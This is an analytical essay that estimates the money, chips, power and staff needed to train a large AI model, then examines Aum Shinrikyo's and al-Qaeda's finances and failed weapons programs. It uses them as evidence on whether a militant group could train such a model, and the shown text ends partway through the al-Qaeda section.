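# Could a terrorist group train a large AI model? The evidence of Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

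## What a large AI training run takes in money, chips and people

A large AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights. A developer's computers set the weights by adjusting them a little at a time while processing an enormous amount of text. This computation, called a training run, uses thousands of specialized chips at once for weeks or months.

A militant group here means an organization outside any government that uses violence for political or religious ends. Three such groups offer the best evidence on whether one could carry out a run like that, because each had money and tried to make weapons that required considerable technical skill. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda organized the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Islamic State governed much of Iraq and Syria for several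 years from 2014 and ran its own arms workshops there. Their weapons projects all came before today's large models, so the evidence is indirect. It concerns how much complicated technical work a violent organization can fund and coordinate.

Whether a terrorist group could train a large model matters to the dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. One argument for publishing is that withholding the weights is futile because others will soon build the same model, so dangerous people will have it either way.

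That argument treats two different cases as one. Another company might build an equivalent model and publish it, so that a militant group could download it at almost no cost, or the group might train the model itself. On the first case, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, has extrapolated from its database that by the start of 2027 there would be around 30 notable models trained with more computation than any it had recorded before 2025, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Nobody knows how many of those developers will publish their weights. Only the second case can be tested against history, and that requires knowing what a training run costs.

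### Counting the calculation

Researchers measure training by compute, the amount of calculation it uses, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, such as an addition, according to Our World in Data. Training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

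Developers often don't disclose how much compute a training run used, so outsiders estimate it. If a company discloses the number of weights and the amount of text, they can calculate the compute, because training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 405 billion weights by 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of very large models. If a company discloses less, Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the run or, failing that, from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried using test scores on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

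Two of these estimates will serve as reference points. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and marks the estimate as low-precision. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and its summary describes this as the largest training run known at the time of writing. The Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

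GPT-4 is now an old model, so its training compute is a useful low threshold. The list of very large models uses an even lower one, 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half of GPT-4's compute. Even so, the 33 entries in the version that runs to mid-2025 come from only a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. All the developers are companies, and most are either very large or have very large backers.

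### The cost of the final run

The final-run cost is the cost of the compute for the one run that yields the model. Two lines of arithmetic give it:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second each chip sustains × 3,600)

final-run cost = chip-hours × hourly price

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The speed is based on Nvidia's H100, a chip that appeared in 2022 and is still the usual reference point in the rental market. Its theoretical maximum is nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. In practice chips are often idle while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and Meta reported between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second per chip for its Llama 3.1-405B run. So 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic sustained speed for a competent team, though a less competent one would get less.

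One H100 at that speed performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 14 million chip-hours, which cost $28 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the developer needs about 6,400 chips running together. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 25 times bigger, so it takes about 350 million chip-hours, costs about $690 million and needs about 160,000 chips to finish in the same 90 days.

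The formula is crude, but its results are fairly close to what two developers have reported. For Llama 3.1-405B it gives 26 million chip-hours, somewhat below the roughly 31 million that Meta reported. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it gives $50 million, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is based on the model's test scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train".

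For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million, compared with the 350 million hours and $690 million above. The hourly price is nearly the same in both estimates ($1.90 to $2.20 in Epoch AI's), so the gap comes from the assumed speed of the chips. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have to sustain about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is fast. Neither total was measured, but a run of this size probably cost in the middle to upper hundreds of millions of dollars at 2025 prices.

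Those prices have gone. In mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while 36 advertised rates from 34 providers had a provisional median of $3.53. The first price is what customers paid and the second is what a stranger sees on a website. Putting each into the formula gives:

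| | GPT-4 scale | Grok 4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 14 million | 350 million |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 6,400 | 160,000 |
| Cost at $2.00 an hour | $28 million | $690 million |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | $38 million | $950 million |
| Cost at $3.53 an hour | $49 million | $1.2 billion |

Neither price is a quote for renting thousands of linked chips for three months, which a customer would have to negotiate. Rental prices for the H100 rose 40% by the spring of 2026, even though the chip was four years old. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI services and to newly funded laboratories competing for the same machines. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of chips of the H100's generation had agreed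 to pay up to twice their original rate, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Anyone who planned a run in 2025 expecting H100 rents to fall would therefore have budgeted too little. Newer chips do more work per hour, however, so the price of a given amount of compute need not follow the price of an H100.

Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to the frontier either. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held for a year after Grok 4, the leading run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $4.8 billion at the October price of $2.74 per H100-hour. This is an extrapolation, and individual models depart from the trend. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, a capable open-weight model of 2024, took only 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $15 million at the same price.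 The cost of training a large model therefore depends heavily on which model is meant. When someone says that others will build *the same* model, the relevant cost is that of the particular model they have in mind.

### What the final-run figure leaves out

Low cost figures for AI models nearly always cover only the final training run. The best-known is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compared well with the leading American ones. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. The report states that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, though many readers took it as the full cost of building the model.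 The sum also leaves out wages, and it counts only rent for the hours used, not the cost of buying the chips.

The program cost is larger because it includes experiments, failed runs, data, staff and facilities as well as the final run. There is now reasonable evidence for the compute portion. Epoch AI compared what three developers spent on compute for their final training runs with what they spent on all compute for research and development. In Ostrovsky's account, the final runs made up less than a quarter of the total at each developer, and most of the compute went to trials, dead ends and unreleased models. One of the three is OpenAI, but the other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies with far smaller budgets, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to the richest developers.

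OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI projected about $9 billion for 2025. According to the same analysis, OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, however, so the cost of the final run can fall while the cost of the whole program rises.

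If the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of a developer's compute spending, the total compute bill is at least four times the cost of that run. At the October price, a GPT-4-scale program would need over $150 million of compute and a Grok 4-scale program $3.8 billion, before salaries. But this multiplier comes from companies that were inventing methods and developing several models at once. A group that copied published methods to produce one model could skip much of that work, though it would also make expensive mistakes that an experienced laboratory no longer makes. For a GPT-4-size model, a fair range for an imitator's compute bill is from a little above $38 million, if nearly everything goes right the first time, to $150 million, if the group works as a normal developer does.

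### Five requirements

To train a large model, a group would need all of the following: money it can actually spend, chips and the electricity to run them, experienced staff, management that lasts for many months, and freedom from interruption.

A group can spend much less on a research program than it takes in. Suppose it takes in $100 million a year and spends $95 million on fighters' pay, weapons, rent and bribes. That leaves $5 million for research, and less of that is usable if it is in cash, because companies that rent out chips by the thousand want contracts and bank transfers. The relevant figure for each group is therefore how much its leaders could have moved into a multi-year technical project without underfunding the activities that kept the group alive.

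Having enough money does not guarantee access to chips, because sellers choose their customers. Chinese AI companies are legal businesses, some with billions to spend, but United States export controls bar them from buying Nvidia's better chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026, and that Nvidia had more than halved its list of authorized buyers in Asia. One proposal would have had Moonshot, an established Chinese laboratory, pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A terrorist group under international sanctions would have more trouble renting chips than Moonshot does.

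Hardware for a training run of GPT-4's size is plentiful. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete over 20 such runs a month, and expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A run of this size is now a modest order for the biggest suppliers, but a group would still need a supplier willing to serve it.

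A group that could not rent computing power would have to build its own cluster and find electricity for it. Epoch AI's method for Grok 4 can be used to estimate how much. An H100 chip draws at most 700 watts. The method multiplies this by 2.03 for switches and other surrounding equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and supply losses, and by 0.75 because machines in training seldom run at their maximum, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The 6,400 chips of a GPT-4-scale run would therefore draw about 8 megawatts on average and 11 at peak. The average is what nearly 7,000 American households consume, and a factory with a good grid connection or a row of large generators could supply it. The 160,000 chips of a Grok 4-scale run would draw about 205 megawatts, with peaks near 275, which would take the output of a power station.

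Larger sites are also hard to hide. xAI built a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines, and researchers at the University of Tennessee later found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from such turbines, had spiked in nearby neighborhoods. Epoch AI identifies the cooling equipment of big data centers in satellite images. Ostrovsky, who describes both examples, adds that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

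The public evidence on staff numbers is thin and consists mostly of lists of contributors. The DeepSeek-V3 report credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), credits more than 500, all of whom worked on the project for at least a fifth of its length. Both companies are large and give credit generously, so the lists overstate the minimum number of people needed. Inflection AI, an American start-up that reported a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, may be a better guide to that minimum. Press reports put its whole staff at around 70 when Microsoft hired most of them the following spring. But Inflection had Nvidia and Microsoft as investors and a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, among its founders, and 70 people of that sort are harder to find than several hundred ordinary engineers.

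Experience matters so much because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from colleagues and which written instructions fail to convey. Published papers describe a model's design in detail, but they are less help when a run starts to go wrong on the twentieth day and someone has to decide whether the fault lies in the data, the settings or a damaged chip. Meanwhile, several thousand machines stand idle at $2.74 an hour each. At GPT-4 scale, a day's standstill costs over $400,000.

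Meta's Llama paper gives the clearest account of what it takes to keep a large run going. The chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so one failure can halt them all. Over 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The system still did useful work more than 90% of the time, and engineers had to make major manual interventions only three times, because they had already built software that detected failures, saved progress at short intervals and restarted the job. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 160,000 chips would stop about every 19 minutes. A run on 6,400 chips would stop about three times a day, which a small, competent team can handle.

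The training run itself takes less time than the preparation, which involves months of collecting and cleaning text, testing designs on small models and getting the cluster to work. Throughout, someone has to keep paying specialists who have not yet produced anything usable, settle their disagreements and resist spending the money on something quicker. Like other complex engineering projects, training a large model requires several kinds of expertise, specialized equipment and sustained coordination, so a militant group's record with laboratories and factories is relevant to whether it could train one.

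A large training run needs protection from interruptions worse than a failed chip. A team that saves its progress can resume after a breakdown or even a power cut of some days, provided it still has a cluster. Saved progress doesn't help if the company renting out the chips closes the account, a court freezes the money, or the police arrest the forty people who understand the system. Companies hardly think about this, since the law protects their premises. A militant group needs sanctuary, which is territory or legal protection that lets it work without police or military interference. It must find this in a place with megawatts of steady electricity where a couple of hundred highly employable engineers, or at the very least several dozen, would agree to live.

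## Aum Shinrikyo: a wealthy cult with its own scientists

On paper, Aum Shinrikyo met most of those requirements. It owned land and cash, had several hundred people in a science department, ran a business that imported computer parts, and operated for years under legal protection in one of the world's richest countries.

Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist from a poor family. After failing to get into university, he opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should start it. The group had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. The weapons programs depended on a smaller number who moved in as monks and nuns, cut ties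 with their families and gave the group everything they owned. Aum had three such members at the end of 1986 and 390 at the end of 1989.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012, second edition) gives the fullest account of the weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former United States Navy secretary, led the study. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some on death row in Tokyo. The prison limited interviews to an hour and did not allow recording. Because the head of the biological program refused to talk, the evidence on his work comes mostly from colleagues' memories. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, so his account is not an independent check on it.

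### Legal protection and a slow police force

In April 1989 the group asked the Tokyo government to register it as a religious corporation, which brings tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. An applicant had to show that people could join and leave freely. Two months earlier, Asahara's lieutenants had strangled a follower who wanted to leave, because he knew that they had covered up another man's accidental death. Officials did not know about the killing, but they rejected the application at first because parents had complained about losing underage children to the group. Followers then confronted the officials, wrote letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor. In August the officials gave in and registered the group, according to Danzig and colleagues.

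The police were much slower to act than the group could have expected. In November 1989 six followers murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against the group, along with his wife and baby son, and left one of the group's badges in the apartment. When the police came to question Asahara 16 days later, he was already in Germany. In 1993 people living near one of the group's Tokyo buildings complained of a terrible smell, which came from a failed attempt to spread anthrax. Police took samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after the subway attack nearly two years later.

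In June 1994 the group released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police concentrated on one of the victims, a local man who had weedkiller at home. Later that year they found traces of nerve-gas production in the soil beside the group's compound near Mount Fuji, but they had no grounds for arrests because Japan had no law against making poison gas. According to Danzig and colleagues, fingerprints in a kidnapping case finally gave the police a reason to plan a raid for March 22, 1995. The group learned of the plan and attacked the Tokyo subway on March 20, killing 13 people. Danzig's team called the pursuit of the group up to then "remarkably lax", a phrase quoted in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

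Aum had a sanctuary for more than five years, in a country with reliable electricity, good universities and shops full of electronics. The sanctuary lasted only until the authorities connected the group with its crimes. Police began raiding its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested about 400 followers in the following months. Between 80% and 90% of the members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

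### How much money there was

The usual figure for Aum's wealth, $1 billion, comes from a Japanese government estimate of over 100 billion yen. The estimate appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by United States Senate staff who visited Japan five months after the subway attack. One of Aum's leaders put its March 1995 net worth higher, at about $1.5 billion.

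Both figures describe assets, much of which were real estate. The Japanese government listed 16 properties in 11 prefectures, along with a helicopter, boats, gold bars and cash. The largest cash find that the Senate staff mention was 700 million yen, or about $7 million, in a single building.

The $1 billion figure is possible only if many people signed over expensive property. Asahara said in 1995 that he had 1,700 monks and nuns. If their gifts had supplied the whole sum, each would have given nearly $600,000 on average, and most of the recruits were in their twenties and thirties. Lay members and businesses also brought in money. The Senate staff describe gifts ranging from a telephone card to a Tokyo house worth millions.

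The group's bankruptcy in 1996 also suggests that the estimates were too high, or that much of the wealth could not be recovered. The trustee could not pay the group's victims in full, and in 2008 the Japanese parliament passed a law to compensate them from public funds. Some assets had disappeared in the meantime, so the shortfall does not measure what the group owned before the attack. Still, $1 billion of recoverable property would have covered the victims' claims many times over.

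The group's behavior gives a better idea of how much it could spend. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, in a campaign that cost about $7 million. He received 1,783 votes. Danzig and colleagues describe the expense as a serious, though short-lived, threat to the group's finances. The group was smaller in 1990 than in 1995, but losing $7 million would not have endangered a group with hundreds of millions in the bank. Its most expensive weapons project on record was a chemical plant. The United Nations estimated that the building and its contents cost about $30 million. Bleek says only that the group had millions of dollars for its unconventional weapons and was willing to spend them. The documented spending on weapons is in the tens of millions over about five years, or a few percent of the wealth that people usually attribute to the group.

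Aum made money by renting out headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, for $10,000 a month, and by selling small bottles of his bathwater for $20 each. It bought or threatened to buy land in communities that didn't want the group there, and one community paid $9.2 million to get rid of it. It also ran noodle shops, a fitness club, a telephone dating service and a tea plantation in Sri Lanka. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found strong circumstantial evidence that it also sold illegal drugs to Japanese gangsters.

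### The computer business

Aum's computer business handled by far the largest sums. In July 1995 the Japanese press, citing police sources, reported that Aum had paid more than $400 million to foreign companies over three years. A computer company run by Aum paid about $300 million of this to a supplier in Taiwan, and nearly $100 million went to other computer-related companies in the United States and elsewhere.

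The money in these reports was the price of computers and parts, so it doesn't show how much the group could spend on research. Followers assembled imported components in a factory at the Mount Fuji compound, and the group sold the machines from a shop in Tokyo, then spent most of the revenue on the next shipment. If the business bought $100 million of parts a year and sold the finished machines for 10% more, it would have kept $10 million a year before paying for the shop, the factory and any wages. The actual profit margin is unknown, and the Senate staff could not say how much any of the group's businesses earned.

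The business did give the group an ordinary commercial reason to buy a lot of electronics abroad, which money alone would not have done. For at least three years, a violent organization imported hardware worth about as much in total as some of the training runs in the previous section, and suppliers treated it as a retailer. Export controls on computer chips were less of an obstacle then than they are for Chinese AI companies today, and Aum was importing parts for personal computers. But a group with a legal business in a friendly country can plainly buy hardware much more easily than a group hiding in the mountains.

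Followers also earned money by programming. In early 2000 Japanese police reported that software companies tied to the group had done work for government bodies, including the Defense Agency, and for many private firms. The companies often worked as subcontractors, and customers had not known who was writing their software. This was a considerable achievement for a group that had by then lost its leader and most of its members. But writing business software to a customer's specification is routine work, and has little to do with managing research, where nobody knows in advance what will work.

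### The scientists

Aum's leaders organized the group like a government, with ministries of construction, health and so on. The science and technology ministry reportedly had over 300 members, "including a number of skilled scientists", as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put it, which implies that many of the 300 were not skilled scientists. Former members told the Senate staff that the group had also recruited poorly educated people to help build its factories.

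The people in charge had good degrees and very little experience:

- Hideo Murai, the science minister, had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at the steel company Kobe Steel. He lost interest in the job after two years and later left to become a monk.
- Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had been a graduate student in virology. The program worked with bacteria.
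- Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and joined before finishing his studies. He was 28 when he first made nerve gas.
- Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, had about a year of hospital training. He helped with both programs and later became one of Danzig's main informants.

Tsuchiya seems to have had reasons for joining other than the group's laboratories, though the Senate staff repeated a report that he joined because they were better than his university's. According to Danzig and colleagues, he became interested in the group after an out-of-body experience at one of its yoga sessions, and he spent his first year as a monk on spiritual training. The group was good at attracting bright, unhappy young people, and those with talent in a useful subject ended up in the laboratory.

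Sources disagree about whether Fumihiro Joyu, the group's spokesman, had studied artificial intelligence. The Senate report, which took its details from the *Japan Times*, says he had a master's degree in the subject and a job at Japan's space agency. Danzig and colleagues say he studied telecommunications and left the space agency after one month. Even if his degree was in AI, he finished it in 1987, when AI research had little in common with training a large model today. The group used him to run its Russian branch and appear on television.

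Aum also tried to get expertise from outside. It looked for recruits in the armed forces and in industry. When police arrested a follower for breaking into the electronics company NEC in November 1994, they found floor plans of six electronics firms and the names of dozens of members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. Other followers burgled a Mitsubishi research center in Hiroshima to steal papers on lasers.

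Aum failed to recruit the few specialists it needed most from Russia, despite having money and a large following there. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists were poor, and many were desperate for work. By a Russian parliamentary count, the group soon had 35,000 followers in Russia, more than in Japan. Application forms asked Russian recruits which of 24 subjects they wanted to pursue, and physics, chemistry and biology were reportedly the most popular. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations confirmed that one employee of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research center, was a member. But Japanese citizens held every top position in the group. In the autumn of 1994, when the chemical plant was in serious trouble, the leaders tried to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers and failed.

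### Four programs compared

This table compares the main weapons programs, using findings from the Senate staff and Danzig's team. The spending figures are incomplete because nobody has published accounts for the group.

| Program | Known spending | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | About $30 million for the plant; laboratory costs unknown | One chemist and a few helpers in the laboratory; about 100 people at the plant | At least 22 deaths from laboratory-made supplies; the plant never produced a weapon |
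| Biological weapons | Unknown | A virologist, a doctor, a physicist and helpers | No known casualties |
| Rifle factory | Unknown | Over 100 | Parts and some finished guns, against a plan for up to 1,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | About $440,000 for an Australian farm and mining leases | A few leaders and a hired geologist | Nothing usable |

Only the chemical program killed anyone, and the expensive part of it, a factory, contributed nothing to those deaths. Tsuchiya made his first nerve gas in a small laboratory in the summer of 1993. Murai then ordered him to produce about 70 tons. Tsuchiya says he was reluctant. He was a laboratory researcher, and an order that size needed a factory. Followers worked around the clock to build one, and the leaders declared it finished in September 1993, within about three months of Tsuchiya's first experiments. Four men who later stood trial admitted helping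 to build it but said they hadn't known what it was for.

In 1995 the Senate staff, relying on Japanese prosecutors, believed that the plant had made 30 kilograms of nerve gas before an accident shut it down. The first edition of the Danzig study also attributed a small amount of the gas to large-scale production. The second edition withdraws this claim and concludes that all the gas was made in the laboratory. The plant never completed all the stages of production, and an accident there in November 1994 led police to take the soil samples that exposed the group. Nakagawa blamed poor project management. He thought Murai and the other man in charge had simply scaled up Tsuchiya's laboratory process without working out how to produce the gas on that scale.

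Aum had a process that worked on a small scale, a sophisticated building, a computerized control system and around 100 workers. But nobody in the group knew how to scale the process up, and none of its leaders had ever done so.

The biological program failed more completely. In 1990 the group produced a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it made 450 metric tons in total. Nakagawa tested the liquid on mice, which showed no sign of poisoning, but some died, so he was unsure whether it was toxic. A follower who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not get ill. The leaders still used the liquid in between 20 and 40 attempted attacks, and nobody noticed any of them.

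Endo then switched to anthrax, and in 1993 the group made almost exactly the same mistake, again moving to mass production without confirming that the product was dangerous. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already asked how a group with impressive resources and dedicated staff could fail so badly. Bleek answers that the group faced too many obstacles for any single one to explain the failure, since it probably never had a dangerous organism and, if it had, would probably have failed at a later step.

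In the most ordinary of the projects, the rifle factory, followers copied a proven Russian design on computer-controlled machine tools that they could buy legally. They began making parts in July 1994, and police later said that more than 100 people had taken part. The group had about eight months before the raids, when its intelligence minister ordered the guns and machines destroyed. Police found completed weapons, but it is unclear how many the factory made because, according to Bleek, the group also bought rifles from the former Soviet Union. The factory certainly fell far short of its target of 1,000. Even so, copying an existing product with existing machines went better than anything that required the group to develop its own production process.

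The nuclear program consisted mostly of purchases and price inquiries. Notebooks that police took from Kiyohide Hayakawa, the construction minister, included a question about the cost of a nuclear warhead and listed several prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish whether those prices came from real negotiations. In 1993 Hayakawa helped the group buy a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia for about $400,000, in an area with a known uranium deposit, along with eight mining leases at around $4,700 each. He told a local geologist that he wanted to export the ore in drums and asked her what a ship would cost. The group had left Australia by October 1994, no closer to building a bomb.

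### Why the results were so poor

Danzig and colleagues emphasize that the leaders did most of the important work themselves. Bleek counts roughly a dozen people in this inner circle, who built things, tested them and drove the trucks. Relying on this group kept the programs secret but shut out nearly everyone with useful skills. When Tsuchiya needed helpers in his laboratory, Murai gave him Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's own wife and a bodyguard, because he trusted them. Tsuchiya later said he couldn't refuse because they all outranked him.

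Rank in Aum depended on Asahara's judgment of a member's spiritual progress, and it determined who got money and people. Endo outranked Tsuchiya, although Tsuchiya was much the better scientist, and he kept promoting biological weapons even though they kept failing. In one attempted assassination in 1993, the group used both men's products on the same target, apparently so that Endo could claim part of the credit. Global Security Newswire reports that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. Obedience to Asahara helped at the start, when he could order a factory and have a hundred people building it at once. It became a handicap when a project ran into a technical problem, because the person who understood the problem was not in a position to argue with a superior who didn't. Murai once ordered a subordinate to build equipment for one of the group's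 trucks despite the subordinate's warning that it would catch fire, and it did so during an attack.

Many of the projects should never have started. Nehorayoff et al.'s *Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear and chemical weapons development efforts* attributes this to a mixture of "unchecked fantastical thinking", self-imposed ideological restrictions and capricious leadership. Asahara took ideas for technology from television cartoons that he had followers describe to him. At a meeting in early 1993 he told his lieutenants to read science fiction and turn what they found into weapons. The group worked on a teleportation device and sent members to a museum in Belgrade to search Nikola Tesla's papers for plans for an earthquake machine. These projects took time from people who were already in short supply. While Tsuchiya was making nerve gas, he was also producing explosives, other poisons and a range of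 drugs on request.

The group limited itself by believing that it should make everything it needed. When a European company wanted two months to deliver a piece of equipment, Asahara ordered his followers to build it, and their version broke down repeatedly. The policy was partly for secrecy, but the leaders also thought that making things themselves would be quicker and cheaper, which it usually wasn't.

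Asahara was also too unpredictable to plan around. Nakagawa told the interviewers that everything the group did depended on Asahara's mood and that the changes of direction had no logical explanation. The leaders tended to drop a project for another when it got difficult, although Danzig and colleagues also found cases in which they kept improving something after it had failed.

In October 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a dishonest land purchase in the village of Namino, on the southern island of Kyushu. The police did not know that the group was building a chemical weapons facility on the land. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled both the chemical and the biological program, removing every trace. The three men spent about 50 days in custody, and the dispute with the village occupied other leaders for much longer. Because the leaders were also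 the weapons makers, the work stopped until 1992.

The same thing happened on New Year's Day 1995, when newspapers reported that police had found nerve-gas residues near the Mount Fuji compound. Tsuchiya had to stop work, and the group destroyed or hid its equipment and research papers. Murai covered the plant with plastic sheeting and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance. The clean-up lasted until the end of February, and Nakagawa says he did not sleep for the first three days. In total, the programs lost well over a year to the two scares, neither of which involved a raid on a weapons site. Danzig concluded that paranoia can itself disrupt such a program, even when the police know very little.

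### Would another group do better?

Much of this sounds like bad luck, or bad leadership of an unusual kind. A sensible group might hire an experienced engineer, ignore the earthquake machine and choose its chief biologist for expertise. Bleek thinks the bungling explains as much of the failure as the difficulty of the task does, and he warns that later groups may be less inept.

Danzig's team goes further and treats the record as evidence of persistence. The group survived accidents, public humiliation, arrests and years without a result, and kept returning to the same kinds of weapon. Tsuchiya went from a few grams of nerve gas to about 30 kilograms in less than a year. Nakagawa believed the group would have achieved mass production with a few more years. This is one former insider's opinion about something that never happened, but it is an informed one, and he also described how badly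 Murai had managed the plant. Global Security Newswire quotes Danzig comparing the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, because their bizarre ideas lead nowhere until one of the chambers "turns out to be loaded".

There are reasons to discount the warning somewhat. Danzig had long argued in Washington for stronger defenses against biological terrorism, and *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) groups the attack scenarios he proposed to the United States government in 2003 with exercises it calls anything from highly exaggerated to hysterical. That criticism concerns his scenarios for germ attacks rather than his research on Aum. The interviews are still the best evidence available, but they support a narrower claim than the roulette comparison suggests. The work of one capable chemist in a small laboratory improved with practice, but the plant, which needed about a hundred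 people and cost $30 million, was no closer to producing a weapon in 1995 than when the leaders declared it finished.

Later groups would also find it harder to get as much time as Aum had. Danzig's team thinks that governments and police have become more alert since 1995 and would probably notice a group building another plant of that size.

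## Al-Qaeda: its budget and its weapons projects

Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, moved to Afghanistan in 1996, and the Taliban, which ruled most of the country, sheltered him until the American invasion of October 2001. Unlike the Japanese officials who had left Aum alone, the Taliban knew whom they were protecting. Bin Laden gave them money, and in return they resisted pressure to hand him over.

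### Thirty million dollars a year

The fullest public account of al-Qaeda's money is the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study that Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote for the 9/11 Commission with access to classified intelligence. The commissioners saw drafts of some of the work but did not approve the text.

The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda needed about $30 million a year before the 9/11 attacks. *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's study, attributes nearly all of this money to donations. Fundraisers collected it in the Gulf countries, especially Saudi Arabia, and most of it came in during Ramadan. Some donors knew where their money was going. Others thought they were giving to charity, but an employee in a distant branch office or an imam at their mosque passed the money to al-Qaeda.

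Bin Laden received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994, when the Saudi government made his family sell his share of the family company and froze the proceeds. American officials long believed, wrongly, that he had inherited about $300 million. Some of the 35 companies credited to him in Sudan, where he lived before Afghanistan, may never have been his, and others were barely viable. The Sudanese government apparently took whatever he still owned there when he left.

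The myth of bin Laden's fortune persisted after it had been corrected. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study of attempts to get nuclear weapons, lists "possibly hundreds of millions" of dollars among al-Qaeda's resources, although the Commission's staff had already concluded that the group lived "essentially hand to mouth", spent money as quickly as it came in and had no central reserve. Bin Laden could have paid for a large project at once with a fortune of $300 million, but not with $30 million a year in donations that were already committed.

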